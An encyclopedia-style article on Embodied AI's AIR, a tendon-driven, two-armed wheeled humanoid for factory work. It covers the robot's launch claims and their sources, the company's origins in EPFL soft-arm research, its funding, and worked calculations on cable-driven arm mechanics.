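# AIR, Embodied AI's humanoid robot for factories

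## What Embodied AI announced in November 2026

AIR is a two-armed robot for factory work, made by Embodied AI, a company in Lausanne, Switzerland, that grew out of research at the city's technical university, EPFL. The company presented the robot on 6 November 2026 at Humanoid Europe, a robotics conference in Munich. AIR is for manual jobs that repeat all day but vary a little each time, which conventional robots handle badly. Embodied AI wants it to do these jobs on the production line beside human workers, without a safety cage.

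AIR has a torso and two arms on a wheeled platform. According to ICTjournal's *Une spin-off de l'EPFL dévoile un robot humanoïde qui apprend au travail* (2026), the heaviest components sit in the torso, and tendons move the arms. The tendons are cables that motors in the body pull to turn the arm's joints. Because the arm does not carry its own motors, it can stay light (about 2 kg, according to an investor). Embodied AI also designed it to give way on contact.

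Embodied AI calls AIR a humanoid robot, which in this industry means a robot with a roughly human upper body, with or without legs. SiliconANGLE describes two versions of a robot from a rival company called Humanoid, one on wheels and one on legs. The wheeled version is primarily for industrial work, where a solid base is an advantage. A robot that handles parts at a bench has little use for legs, and wheels can move it between benches on a flat factory floor.

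The names "Embodied AI" and "AIR" are easily confused with others. "Embodied AI" is also the name of a research field, the study of AI systems that have a body and act in the physical world. Aalborg University's *Robotics & Embodied AI* uses the phrase in this sense for a research group that explores how having a body affects the way a system learns and makes decisions. The Linux Foundation's *LF AI & Data Foundation Welcomes AIRSEAI* also uses it this way, in describing an open-source project whose name starts with "AIR". The robot AIR is also different from two Chinese robots, AgiBot's G2 Air and Unitree's R1 Air. The R1 Air is a cheap humanoid for developers and, according to Humanoid.guide's *Unitree’s $4,900 R1 Air Pushes Humanoids Toward Mass Market*, is not yet a direct solution for industrial tasks such as assembly.

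### The claims and the people behind them

Embodied AI announced AIR in a press release, *Embodied AI Unveils AIR, a Physically Safe Humanoid Robot* (2026). The company claims it built the robot in nine months. It probably built on existing work, since the same AI software already runs on an earlier product, a fixed workstation with two robot arms that one customer uses on its production line.

The company also claims that AIR works safely alongside factory teams. So far, this claim is about the robot's design. Netzwoche's *Dieser Schweizer Roboter lernt seine Aufgaben direkt in der Fabrik* (2026) reports that, according to Embodied AI, the design is guided by ISO/TS 15066:2016, a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. The CE marking, the manufacturer's declaration that a machine meets the EU's legal requirements, is not due until 2027.

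"Learns on the job" refers to a procedure in which a person first guides the robot through a new task by remote control (teleoperation) while the system records what happens. The robot then trains on the recordings until it can do the task alone. Embodied AI says this takes about a month.

The release further has global manufacturers already testing the robot. ICTjournal likewise reports trials at several manufacturers, and gives no names.

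The firmest evidence of contracts is a set of paid pilots. These are modest contracts in which a customer pays for a limited trial, without necessarily committing to buy anything afterwards. Embodied AI says it has run such pilots with large manufacturers, including a consumer electronics maker and a global supplier to the automotive and industrial sectors. The electronics maker is an original equipment manufacturer (OEM), a company that makes finished products such as cars or electronics. The supplier may not be one, since companies that sell parts to carmakers are usually suppliers to OEMs rather than OEMs themselves.

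The pilots did not involve AIR in particular. Embodied AI reports an average success rate of 95 percent from them, but ICTjournal points out that this figure is for the robots the company had already deployed. Readers who see "tested with global manufacturers" next to "95 percent" in the launch coverage could easily conclude that the new humanoid achieved that rate.

Nearly everything public about AIR comes from people with a stake in its success. The press release is the company's own. The two Swiss trade articles are close to being one source. Alexia Muanza wrote the French text, which ICTjournal published on 10 November, and Netzwoche ran an edited German translation a day later, so agreement between them confirms nothing. Muanza carefully attributes the figures to whoever supplied them, so readers can see how much rests on the company's word.

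The two versions also differ in places, most importantly on how quickly the robot learns a new task. In the French version it *can* become autonomous in less than a month, while in the German version it should *as a rule* do so within a month. The French claim would be true even if this had happened only once, on an easy task, whereas the German claim describes the normal case. A factory manager would plan very differently around the two. With only these articles as evidence, the weaker French claim is the safer one to rely on.

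The remaining source is Look AI Ventures, a Prague venture fund that has invested in Embodied AI. It supplied the figures for the arms' weight and lifting capacity. The fund may well know these details, but it gains if the product looks good, and its figures are not independent laboratory measurements. *České peníze podpoří roboty, kteří se přímo u výrobní linky učí*, by the Czech journalist Iva Brejlová, covered the fund's investment before the launch. The article does not mention AIR, but it explains how the company's robots work and what the company wants them for.

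### Why people still do some repetitive work by hand

Conventional industrial robots are built for repetition, but they repeat a fixed path, so a task that a worker does hundreds of times a day can still be hard to automate. An engineer defines a series of points in space, the arm moves through them in order, and the gripper opens and closes at fixed moments. A good industrial arm will return to the same point within a small fraction of a millimetre for years. But the program only works if the part is in the position and orientation the engineer assumed.

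Factories work hard to make this assumption true. They use trays with a moulded slot for each part, feeders that deliver screws point first, and fixtures that clamp a workpiece in exactly one position. For rigid parts in large numbers, this is well worth the effort. In explaining its investment in Mind Robotics, the venture capital firm a16z calls today's industrial robots extraordinarily good at "repeatable, dimensionally-stable tasks in tightly-controlled environments", but says a large share of the valuable work in a factory is very different.

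One example is taking a short cable from a bin and plugging it into a socket on a circuit board. Each cable curls differently depending on how it was packed, and its connector may point in any direction or be upside down. A robot that follows a fixed path would often fail to grab the cable.

Suppose the robot does grip the cable, 40 mm behind the tip of the connector, and the cable bends by 5 degrees over that length. The tip is then about 3.5 mm to one side of where it would be if the cable were straight (40 mm × sin 5°). If the socket tolerates an error of half a millimetre, this is seven times too much, and the robot will push the connector against the board and perhaps bend the pins. These numbers are illustrative, but with any soft part, the gripper's exact position is not enough to determine where the part is. A person hardly notices the difficulty. They glance at the connector, roll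 it between their fingers until it faces the right way, feel for the edge of the socket and push until it clicks.

Conventional automation has ways around this. The factory could put every connector into a fixture beforehand, but somebody would have to load the fixture, which only moves the manual work to an earlier step. Or engineers could add a camera and write software that locates the connector and corrects the path. This can work, and factories do use such systems, but the engineers have to anticipate the ways the cable may lie, tangle or cover its connector, and write a response to each.

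Product changes make matters worse, because each new variant with a longer cable or a socket in another corner needs a new program. The investor Neb Mala estimates in *Why We Invested in Trener Robotics* that reprogramming a robot takes 60 to more than 200 person-hours per changeover. For a factory that changes over once a month, that is 720 to more than 2,400 hours a year, while a full-time employee works about 1,700. At the upper end, a robot that replaced one assembly worker on one shift would need more hours of engineering than it saved in assembly, and engineers are more expensive than assembly workers. For a plant that makes the same product for three years, the reprogramming time would be negligible.

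Changing the robot can cause the same trouble as changing the product. EPFL's *How to teach the same skill to different robots* explains that two robots for similar jobs may have different joint arrangements or movement limits, so a task programmed for one often cannot run on the other. A factory that upgrades its robots may have to reprogram its tasks from scratch.

Mala and a16z have both invested in companies that promise to solve this problem, so they have reason to describe it as large, and Mala's range in particular is best read as an investor's estimate. The EPFL researchers have no such investment, though they too were presenting their own remedy. Whatever the size of the problem, its basic cause is that a stored path cannot adjust to a cable that has moved.

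People therefore do the work, and European manufacturers worry about who will replace them. Fortune (2025), in an article on Sunrise Robotics, another maker of two-armed industrial robots, reported that close to a third of Europe's 32 million manufacturing workers will retire within a decade, and that companies already say they cannot find enough young workers to replace them. Workers on these lines still do jobs such as cutting, welding, fastening and bolting partly by hand. According to Brejlová, Embodied AI sees its automation as a way to keep European manufacturing competitive while high-volume production moves to other regions.

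The cobot, short for collaborative robot, was one earlier attempt to close the gap between robots and manual work. It is a robot arm designed to work near people without a safety cage, which made it easier to put a robot at an ordinary workbench. Cobots alone do little about the cable, because a cobot that follows a programmed path needs the part to be in the expected position, just as a caged robot does. AIR has to be both safe enough to stand beside a worker and adaptable enough to be useful there.

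For adaptability, Embodied AI relies on a policy, a trained program that turns camera images and the positions of the robot's joints into movements. Unlike a path, which fixes the arm's movements in advance, a policy works out the next movement from what the cameras show at that moment, so if the connector lies 3 cm further to the left, the arm can reach further left. The policy learns this without hand-written rules, from recorded demonstrations in which a human operator did the task by teleoperation with the cable in different positions. It is harder to say how well the policy copes with a position that no demonstration covered, which depends largely on how varied the recordings were.

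Embodied AI's job advertisement for a *Software Engineer, Robot Learning & Interfaces* fits this description. It lists several kinds of policy among the tools that the new engineer would build into the company's systems, along with work on the interfaces for teleoperation and data collection. Brejlová reports that the company trains several small models for specific tasks and has them work together, so that a robot can manage variations within a task. When a robot meets an unfamiliar situation, a remote operator can correct it, which keeps the line running and provides new training data.

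Training AIR this way may not take less work than reprogramming a conventional robot. A month of full-time teleoperation would be about 160 hours of work, which falls within Mala's range for reprogramming. The actual figure may be much lower, since an operator need not be at the controls for the whole month, but ICTjournal gives no figure for operator hours. If it is close to 160, AIR saves little time on setting up a new task. Its advantages would then be that it could do jobs that a robot following a fixed path cannot, and that someone who knows the task could teach it, whereas reprogramming usually takes a specialised engineer.

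Embodied AI says that each deployment produces data that makes the next robots quicker to train, and Netzwoche adds that robots should be able to pass learned skills on to other robots. If so, the tenth factory that wants cables plugged in would need far less than a month, and the comparison with reprogramming would be quite different. Neither article says how long a second or third robot takes to learn the same task, which would settle the question.

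## From soft robot arm to company, 2023 to 2025

Embodied AI began under the name Helix Robotics, with a soft arm modelled on an elephant's trunk. Motors pulled on cables running down the arm's sides to bend it along its whole length, and it had no elbow or wrist. Qinghua Guan and Francesco Stella built it at EPFL's CREATE lab under Josie Hughes, in a collaboration with the Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) in the Netherlands, where Cosimo Della Santina works. The team published the design in 2023 in *Trimmed helicoids*, a paper in the journal *npj Robotics*. According to EPFL's *Soft, elephant trunk-like robot for close interaction with humans*, a patent application and a joint EPFL and TU Delft start-up existed by then. Stella became the start-up's chief executive, with Hughes and Della Santina as scientific heads.

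### Why soft arms are hard to position

The paper's full title includes the phrase "high precision, large workspace, and compliant interactions". An arm is compliant if it gives way when something pushes against it. Precision and compliance are hard to combine because a stiffer arm is generally more precise but less compliant.

Suppose a rigid arm needs a force of 20 newtons to move its tip by 1 mm, and a soft arm needs only 0.2 newtons. If each arm travels 20 mm too far and presses on someone's hand, the rigid arm pushes with 400 newtons, roughly the weight of a 40 kg load, unless something stops it first. The soft arm pushes with only 4 newtons, but it is also worse at holding its position under load. When each arm picks up a half-kilogram bottle, which weighs about 5 newtons, the rigid arm sags by 0.25 mm and the soft arm by 25 mm.

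Soft material also makes an arm harder to control precisely. A rigid arm has a sensor in each joint, and since its links have fixed lengths, the joint angles determine where the tip is. A soft arm bends along its whole length, so a handful of angles cannot fully describe its shape. Its material also springs back slowly and incompletely after a bend, an effect called hysteresis. The same pull on the same cable can therefore leave the tip in different places, depending on how the arm moved beforehand. *A Bioinspired Soft Manipulator Based on Wave Spring Structure* lists precise control despite hysteresis as one of two basic obstacles for soft arms. The other, which the EPFL team tackled first, is finding a structure that can deform a long way and remain stable.

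### How the trimmed helicoid works

The simplest soft arm is a hollow rubber cylinder with cables along its wall. Pulling one cable should bend the cylinder towards that side, but it also compresses the cylinder lengthwise. According to *Data-Driven Precision Control of Soft Helicoid Robots* (2026), such cylinders tend to bulge and buckle as a result. After that, pulling in more cable no longer reliably produces more bend, so a controller can't depend on it to set the arm's position.

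Harder rubber does not solve this, because it raises the resistance to bending and to squeezing by the same factor. A solid round rod of radius r, made of a material with stiffness E, has a bending resistance of Eπr⁴/4 and a squeezing resistance of Eπr². Their ratio is r²/4, which does not depend on E. A rod that resists squeezing well enough to be controllable may therefore be too stiff to bend.

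The trimmed helicoid changes the shape instead. A helicoid is a surface like a spiral ramp. *Design of Trimmed Helicoid Soft-Rigid Hybrid Robots* (2025) describes the trimmed version as a set of interlocking helices with a cylinder cut out of the middle, very similar to a wave spring (a spring made of wavy flat wire). This leaves an open lattice of flexible strips that wind around a hollow core. Five parameters define the structure: its length, its outer radius, the size of the hole, the number of helicoids and their thickness. A designer can vary a few of these to change the ratio of bending stiffness to lengthwise stiffness, which is fixed in a plain rod of a given radius. The EPFL team used computer models to look for the geometry with the best workspace and compliance.

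*Cosserat Modeling of Trimmed Helicoid Soft Arms with a Separated-Section Constitutive Law* (Qin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines where the softness of such an arm comes from. The strips join only at scattered crossings, and between the crossings they can shift relative to one another. A conventional model, which treats all the material in a slice of the arm as moving together, predicted that a 9-newton pull on one cable would turn the end of the arm by 8°. A model that allowed for the shifting predicted 71°. The shifting cut resistance to bending and resistance to stretching each to about a tenth, and left resistance to twisting almost unchanged. Because it reduced the first two about equally, the shifting alone cannot explain why these arms bend easily but resist squeezing. The shape and position of the strips must account for that. The model that allowed for shifting still had position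 errors of 7 to 8 percent when the researchers checked it against 103 measured configurations.

Three cables, spaced 120° apart around the arm, control each section. *Learning to Move in Rhythm* (2025), which used the Helix arm as a test platform, treats the cable lengths as fully determining its shape. The geometry is fairly simple if each section bends in a circular arc. A cable on the inside of the bend has a shorter way to go than the centreline, and a cable on the outside has a longer way. For a section with a centreline of length l that bends by an angle θ (in radians) in direction φ, the length of cable j is

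lⱼ = l − Rθ cos(φ − φⱼ)

where R is the distance from the centreline to the cable and φⱼ is the cable's position around the arm.

If R is 50 mm and the section bends 60° directly towards the first cable, that cable must shorten by about 52 mm while the other two lengthen by 26 mm each. Shortening all three by 10 mm compresses the section by 10 mm without bending it. An error of 1 mm in the first cable changes the bend by about 0.8°. If the tip is 600 mm further along the arm, this error moves it by about 8 mm.

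The Helix arm had five helicoid modules in a row and nine motors. Three motors moved the first module, three moved the second and third together, and three moved the last two. *Control the Soft Robot Arm with its Physical Twin* (2025) describes a similar arm with its motors in the base. The cables for its outer sections run through low-friction tubes so that pulling them disturbs the inner sections as little as possible.

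Lengthwise stiffness also helps such an arm hold a weight. When the arm reaches out sideways and the motors hold the cables still, a weight at the tip can bend the arm downwards only by shortening it, because the cable along the top barely stretches. An arm that resists shortening therefore sags less. This fits the observation in *Control the Soft Robot Arm with its Physical Twin* that the structure increases load capacity and workspace but makes the arm somewhat less compliant. That tradeoff is hard to avoid, since the arm resists a person pushing down on it just as it resists the weight.

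### How well the arm repeated its movements

Hughes described the new arm as highly precise and "inherently safe", but EPFL's announcement gives no measurements for either. *Toward Long-Lasting Large-Scale Soft Robots* (Stella, Pei and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up study of the same arm, gives some numbers on precision. It examines how much the arm's movements changed after it had spent time in a bent position.

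The researchers held the arm in a strained pose for up to four minutes, then had it trace the same loop repeatedly for 50 minutes while cameras recorded its position. After the hold, the loop had shifted by up to 13 mm, or 1.5 percent of the arm's length, which makes the arm nearly 90 cm long. The shift shrank as the arm repeated the motion.

To find a better material, the researchers made the same module in five ways. They compressed each one repeatedly and measured what share of the energy it lost, which indicates hysteresis. They also moved each module in a circle for 90 minutes and compared its average position in the first and last rounds.

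| Material and manufacturing method | Lengthwise stiffness (N/mm) | Energy lost | Relative drift | Approximate cost per module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU, melted filament | 1.07 | 18% | 15% | $5 |
| TPU, laser-fused powder | 1.13 | 12% | 8% | $28 |
| TPU, powder fused by the Multi Jet process | 0.57 | 14% | 7% | $80 |
| F80 resin, hardened by light | 0.28 | 3% | 2% | $5 |
| EPU40 resin, hardened by light | 0.29 | 10% | 8% | $40 |

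TPU is thermoplastic polyurethane, a rubbery plastic. The original arm used the first version in the table, which lost the most energy and drifted the most. F80 resin was by far the most repeatable and as cheap as any, but it was too soft lengthwise to support the assembled arm. Stella and colleagues chose laser-fused TPU. It was stiff for a soft robot, but a 10-newton push, roughly the weight of a litre of water, would still shorten one module by about 9 mm.

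In the extreme cases, the rebuilt arm shifted a quarter as far as it had before, so a 13 mm error would fall to about 3 mm. The paper's abstract cites this 75 percent reduction, but the typical gain was smaller. After holds of 20 seconds to two minutes, the average shift fell by half. In the tests that varied how far the researchers strained the arm, it fell by a quarter, excluding the mildest strain.

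An error of 3 mm is still six times the half-millimetre tolerance of the cable-and-socket job described earlier. A camera could help the robot correct some of the error, and a robot that never holds a strained pose for minutes would drift less. But the arm was a long way from industrial repeatability. The researchers measured no contact forces on the complete arm, so these experiments did not test how gently it touched people.

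In 2023, the team had said its computer models were so accurate that it "only had to build one version of the arm". The follow-up qualifies that claim, because the second version kept the geometry but changed the material. A later paper, *Data-Driven Precision Control of Soft Helicoid Robots*, supports that change. It rejects filament printing for this structure because the method introduces defects that repeated cable loads make worse, and it reports hysteresis below 1.5 percent with another process.

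### The first sale and the first money

startup.ch's *Embodied AI SA*, a profile in a Swiss start-up directory, dates the first sale to 15 August 2024. The buyer was the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and the product was a "minimum viable product", meaning the simplest version that a customer can use. The profile gives no price. A single arm for a university suggests that other researchers found it useful, but reveals little about industrial demand.

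Eleven days later, Venture Kick, a Swiss funding programme for new companies, announced an award of CHF 40,000 to Helix Robotics. According to *CHF 40,000 for soft robot manipulators, automated gentle organoid sorting* (2024), Kai Junge had joined the team to lead hardware and Max Polzin to lead software, and both were meant to bring in experience of industrial manufacturing. The team wanted to reach "TRL 5", the fifth of nine technology readiness levels, at which developers have shown that a technology works in a realistic environment but are still several levels from a finished product.

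In February 2025 Helix Robotics won the programme's third stage, which brought its total support to CHF 150,000 (BioAlps, *Helix Robotics receives CHF 150,000 from Venture Kick*, 2025). That is the programme's maximum per project, so it almost certainly includes the earlier CHF 40,000. The company planned to spend the money, which would pay for about one engineer for a year in Switzerland, on business development and marketing.

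The first target markets were food handling and laboratory automation. Food suits a soft arm because fruit bruises easily, varies in shape and rarely needs placing to the millimetre. Laboratory work requires more precision. The wells of a standard 96-well sample plate are 9 mm apart, so an arm that had drifted by 13 mm would put a sample in the wrong one. An arm with an error of 3 mm would probably still hit the right well, but only narrowly. According to the February announcement, the robotic arm market was worth $7.7 billion in 2022 and would exceed $13 billion by 2030, growing about 7 percent a year. These figures cover all robotic arms, though, and most buyers had no particular need for a soft one.

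The same announcement said that Helix Robotics was changing its name to Embodied AI. It gave no reason, though the new name fits a company that no longer wants to be known for one spiral structure. The company later moved further from its original markets by turning to factory customers.

### When the company was founded

FounderNest's *Embodied AI*, a company database entry, gives the founding date as 2023, while startup.ch gives July 2025. The dates probably refer to different events, so both can be right. The researchers launched Helix Robotics as a start-up project in 2023, but it was not yet a legal company, since Venture Kick still called it a "soon-to-be-incorporated company" in August 2024. July 2025 is the likely date of incorporation.

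This also means the sale to MIT came before the company legally existed. Only the programme's rule that start-ups incorporate within nine months fits poorly. Helix Robotics had reached the second stage by August 2024, so incorporating in July 2025 would be late, but such deadlines can slip.

OnlineInfo.ch's *Embodied AI SA* (2026), a copy of Swiss commercial register data from May 2026, lists no founding date, so it does not settle which month the company was founded. It lists the company as a Swiss stock corporation with a share capital of CHF 129,795.36. This is the nominal value of the shares, and start-up investors usually pay far more than that. The registered purpose is to bring robots into society by augmenting people rather than replacing them, and it still mentions soft manipulation.

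FounderNest lists a grant of $233,460 from an unnamed source on 21 January 2026, and a total of $398,370 raised. The difference of about $165,000 matches the value of Venture Kick's CHF 150,000 in early February 2025, so the total seems to consist of that money and this one grant. If so, it leaves out the investment by Look AI Ventures, for which ICTjournal gives no amount. The $398,370 total is unconfirmed and probably a minimum.

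### What AIR kept from the soft arm

AIR still has cable-driven arms that give way on contact, but they no longer appear to bend along their whole length. The Helix arm was flexible from base to tip, whereas AIR's two arms have joints, and ICTjournal's description of them does not mention a helicoid. A jointed arm with stiff links avoids much of the drift that Stella and colleagues measured, because its shape does not depend on how long a piece of plastic has been bent. It can also carry more without sagging, which matters for a robot that is supposed to lift up to 5 kg per arm. How much of AIR's compliance comes from soft material, and how much from the cables and motors, is unclear from the public descriptions.

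*Bridging Embodiment Gaps* (2025) describes a design between the two, a research arm called Embuddy. It is about a metre tall and alternates ordinary rotating joints with three cable-driven soft segments. Each soft segment bends in only one plane and its centreline cannot compress, so it has far less freedom of movement than a section of the Helix trunk. The first segment can bend by 80° and the other two by up to 50° each. Embuddy would make sense as a step from the trunk towards AIR, but the resemblance alone does not show that Embodied AI developed AIR that way.

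## Building AIR in nine months, 2026

Embodied AI launched AIR on 6 November 2026, so a nine-month build would have begun in early February. The company already had a humanoid in development by then. On 14 January it advertised four student projects, under the title *Robotics master thesis*, on a robot with two arms, a head and a torso on a wheeled base. Embodied AI describes the robot as "lightweight" and "tendon-driven", and rules out legs. The name AIR does not appear, but the description fits so well that this was probably the same robot at an early stage.

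### What the nine months can cover

The company's claim can still be true. The phrase "Built in just 9 months", from *Embodied AI Unveils AIR, a Physically Safe Humanoid Robot*, gives no start or end date. Manufacturers were already testing the robot at the launch, according to the same release, so a working version must have existed some time before. If the nine months ended in early October, they began in early January, before the advertisement. The claim would be wrong only if Embodied AI meant that it started from nothing in February.

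It is harder to tell how much hardware existed in January, but the company seems to have had arms in some form, and perhaps little else. One student was to build a simulation of the robot, starting with the arms and expanding to the whole machine, and match it to "existing hardware". The head was unfinished, because another student was to choose its cameras and motors and work out how it should move. Embodied AI wanted movements like those of a Star Wars droid, so that people nearby could tell what the robot was about to do. The projects were for the coming semester, which at EPFL starts in February, so students may have done some of the work on AIR within the nine months.

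Around the end of 2025 the company was also looking for someone to lead its hardware team. Its job ad, *Senior Robotics Engineer*, lists grippers and "compliant structures" among the things to design, but not a humanoid. It also lists experience of taking prototypes to mass production. Anyone hired would probably have arrived after the company had chosen the basic design.

The research behind the robot is older still. Francesco Stella, the chief executive, defended his doctoral thesis on the design and control of soft robots in January 2025, supervised by Josie Hughes and Cosimo Della Santina (Stella, 2025). By then the team had spent years driving a soft arm with cables and had sold one to MIT. Embodied AI has continued that work. In September 2026 it was advertising online for someone to set up an office in Rome and develop soft arms there in two EU-funded projects, preferably someone with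 experience of tendon-driven systems (*Robotics Technical Lead*). The humanoid and the soft arm now look like separate product lines that both use cables to move.

Embodied AI's *Robotics Hardware Intern*, which was online in April 2026 but may be older, lists more than CHF 1 million in "non-dilutive" funding, meaning grants and prizes for which a company gives up no shares. At about CHF 150,000 per engineer per year, CHF 1 million would pay about nine engineers for nine months. FounderNest's figure of $398,370 for the total raised is therefore much too low. Investors had added more money by the end of September, and Brejlová reports that the venture firm Faber VC led the round.

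Roboy, an earlier tendon-driven humanoid, has a similar history. The Verge Today's *Roboy humanoid robot to be built over nine months* (2012) gives the same construction time and reports that Roboy's builders based it on Ecce, an older robot that already had a tendon system. Nine months is plausible for a team that has solved the main problems before.

Nine months is not unusually fast for a first prototype. Its rival Humanoid (2025) claims to have gone from initial design to working prototype in five months for its robot on legs, and in seven for its wheeled robot, which is closer to AIR. It puts the industry average at 18 to 24 months. These figures come from companies advertising their own speed, and the industry average has no source. But the Paris start-up UMA also showed journalists a working humanoid nine months after its founding, according to French Tech Journal's *UMA Shows Its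 Hand*.

For AIR, too, "built" probably means a working prototype rather than a finished product. Embodied AI's job ad *Junior Robotics Engineer*, online in June 2026, about halfway through the nine months, still includes designing circuit boards and mechanical parts and revising them after tests. Engineers there are supposed to do what a project needs rather than perfect one subsystem. Applicants may also describe a prototype they built quickly and showed to a customer even though it "wasn't perfect". Showing customers an early prototype is a sensible way to find out what a factory wants, but it leaves the slower work of making the robot durable and certifying it for later. ICTjournal reports that Embodied AI was planning to open orders only after the launch.

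### Motors in the torso, cables to the joints

A conventional robot arm has a motor and a set of gears in or near each joint, so the shoulder motor has to lift the elbow motor, and both have to lift the wrist motors. AIR avoids this by keeping its motors in the torso. According to Netzwoche, the gears are there too.

Embodied AI has not published the details, but such drives generally work as follows. Gears convert the motor's fast, weak motion into a slower, stronger one, and the last gear turns a drum that winds up a cable. The cable runs into the arm and around a pulley attached to the part that has to move. When the drum pulls in the cable, the pulley turns and the joint bends. A cable can only pull, so something else has to bend the joint back, usually a second cable on the other side of the pulley, much as the triceps straightens an elbow that the biceps has bent.

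Look AI Ventures says each of AIR's arms weighs about 2 kg, which is light but believable for an arm whose motors are outside it. *YOR* (2026) describes a two-armed mobile robot for homes with arms that weigh 4.2 kg each, which its builders chose partly for their low weight.

It is unclear from the investor's figures whether the 2 kg includes the hand. If the payload of up to 5 kg includes it, a 0.8 kg hand would leave at most 4.2 kg for the part. The 5 kg maximum probably applies only when the load is close to the body, and perhaps only for a short time.

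### How much a light arm saves

The turning force at a joint, or torque, equals the tension in the cable multiplied by the radius of the pulley:

τ = T × r

AIR's dimensions are not public, but suppose the arm is 0.6 m long, its weight is spread evenly, and it reaches straight out to the side with a 5 kg load in its hand. The load produces a torque at the shoulder of 5 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 0.6 m, or 29.4 N·m. The arm's own weight acts halfway along it and adds 2 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 0.3 m, or 5.9 N·m, for a total of about 35 N·m. On a pulley with a radius of 4 cm, the cable needs a tension of about 880 N, roughly the weight of a 90 kg person.

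The table compares this with two heavier arms of the same length.

| Mass of the arm | Shoulder torque, empty hand | Shoulder torque with 5 kg | Tension on a 4 cm pulley with 5 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kg | 5.9 N·m | 35 N·m | 880 N |
| 4.2 kg | 12 N·m | 42 N·m | 1,040 N |
| 20 kg | 59 N·m | 88 N·m | 2,210 N |

Against a 20 kg arm, the saving is large. Against a 4.2 kg arm it is only about a sixth when both carry 5 kg, because the load then accounts for most of the torque. The light arm does better when the hand is empty or holds something small, such as a cable connector. Then it needs half the torque of the 4.2 kg arm and a tenth of that of the 20 kg arm. (The table is a little unfair to the 20 kg arm, since real heavy arms carry much of their weight near the shoulder.)

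Posture matters as much as weight. If the robot folds its arm and holds the load 0.3 m from the shoulder, the torque falls by half. *RAIPAL* (2026), a paper on a strong humanoid arm, notes that people also pull their arms in for heavy work. It adds that motors heat up while they hold a load still, so an arm may be able to hold a load for ten seconds but not for ten minutes. A single payload figure doesn't show this limit. Motors in a torso probably have more room for cooling than motors in a slim arm.

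AIR's torso and base have to carry the relocated motors, which still add to the robot's mass when it drives around. A motor in the torso also affects how heavy the arm feels, because anyone who pushes the arm aside has to spin the motor through the gears. If the motor turns 100 times for each turn of the joint, its inertia is multiplied by 100² = 10,000 at the joint. A small rotor with an inertia of 0.00005 kg·m² would then feel like an extra 1.4 kg at the hand, compared with 0.7 kg for the arm itself if it is treated as a uniform rod. Lower gear ratios reduce this effect, but they require stronger and usually heavier motors.

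### Why stretch makes the arm yield and sag

If AIR's arms give way on contact as intended, cable stretch may be part of the reason. If a pull of 200 N lengthens the shoulder cable by 1 mm, the tension of 880 N would stretch it by 4.4 mm. On a pulley with a 4 cm radius, this would let the joint turn about 6.3°, and the hand, 600 mm away, would sink about 66 mm.

The same stretch softens a collision. Pushing the hand of this imaginary arm by 20 mm takes about 18 N if the motor holds still. In the earlier comparison of a rigid and a soft arm, the same 20 mm produced 400 N and 4 N. The stretch also puts a spring between the person and the motor, so in the first moment of a collision the person mostly meets the light arm and whatever it is holding. (The section on safety deals with the limits on contact forces.)

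An arm that sinks by 66 mm cannot plug in a connector, so a robot like this has to correct the error. A sensor on the joint can detect the missing 6.3°, and the motor can then pull in another 4.4 mm of cable. A sensor on the motor would miss the error, because it measures only how much cable the drum has wound in, and the cable stretches beyond the drum. To place the hand within half a millimetre, as the socket in the earlier example requires, the joint sensor would have to measure the shoulder angle to about 0.05°. The robot could correct any remaining error using cameras that see the hand and the socket.

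Correcting the stretch can also undo its benefit. If the arm hangs low because a worker is leaning on it, a controller that restores its position will push back against the worker. One solution, used in *YOR*, is to calculate the force needed to hold the arm up against gravity and supply exactly that, while resisting other forces only weakly. The motors cancel the arm's weight in advance, so the arm stays up even at low stiffness settings.

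This works only if the controller has correct information about what the hand is holding. If a 5 kg part slips out of the gripper, the motors keep pushing up for a moment as if the part were still there. In the example, the stretch alone would make the hand jump up by about 55 mm.

*CEER2* (2026) shows how far software can adjust an arm's stiffness. The researchers used a force gauge to pull a humanoid's hand 2 inches at three stiffness settings. This took 10.9, 17.2 and 28.0 newtons, or stiffnesses of about 215, 339 and 551 newtons per metre. The softest setting was nominally 100 newtons per metre, so the arm was about twice as stiff as intended, though the measurement was rough. With the cable assumed in the example, an arm that gave only through cable stretch would have a stiffness of about 890 newtons per metre at the hand, somewhat stiffer than any of these.

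The researchers could also change the stiffness while the robot worked, and a higher vertical stiffness reduced how far the hand dropped under a 3 kg load. An arm with this ability could be stiff when it pushes a plug into a socket and soft when a worker reaches past it. A cable's stiffness is fixed, but it still works as a spring if the software fails. *RAIPAL* concludes from studies of human movement that safe and accurate contact comes from a yielding arm with constant feedback rather than from extreme stiffness. AIR's general design fits this conclusion, but nobody has published measurements of how safe or accurate its contact is.

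Designers can also reduce the stretch mechanically. A pulley with twice the diameter halves the cable's tension, which halves the stretch, and each millimetre of stretch then turns the joint half as far. The sag in the example would fall from 66 mm to about 17 mm. But the shoulder would be bulkier, and the motor would have to wind in twice as much cable for every movement.

Stretch makes the arm bounce like a load on a spring, a problem that sensors cannot easily remove. With these numbers, the arm would bounce about twice a second when loaded and about six times a second when empty. If the robot stops suddenly with 5 kg in its hand, it has to wait for the bouncing to die down or use its motors to damp it. Moving more slowly avoids this but makes each part take longer to handle.

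### Friction, coupled joints and wear

Every bend in a cable's path adds friction. If a cable slides around a fixed guide, the tension on one side can exceed the tension on the other by a factor of up to

e^(μθ)

where μ is the coefficient of friction and θ the total angle of the bends in radians. For a fairly slippery cable (μ = 0.1) and bends that add up to 180°, the factor is about 1.37. To produce 880 N at the shoulder, the motor would have to pull with about 1,210 N.

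The larger problem may be that friction makes it harder for the robot to sense forces on its hand. Many robots estimate these forces from the effort of their motors, so they don't need force sensors in the arm. In the example, friction would hide a downward push on the hand of up to about 22 N, because a push of that size could raise the tension at the joint without changing anything at the motor. Pulleys on ball bearings have far less friction than fixed guides, and a force sensor at the joint avoids the problem, but both add parts and weight to an arm whose main advantage is lightness.

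*Educational SoftHand-A* (2025), a paper on a tendon-driven hand made of LEGO, describes the same problem on a small scale. In an earlier hand, simpler joints increased friction on the tendons, so the hand transmitted less force and adapted less well to objects. Its designers recovered some of the lost force and adaptability by putting springs between the tendons and the motor. A hand closing around an object can tolerate springs more easily than an arm that has to hold a position.

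Cables can also make one joint move another. The elbow's cable has to pass the shoulder. If it runs over a pulley there with a radius of 2 cm, raising the shoulder by 60° changes the length of the cable's path by about 21 mm. If the elbow pulley has a radius of 4 cm, this change bends the elbow by 30° without a command. The wrist's cables pass both joints, so moving either one also moves the wrist.

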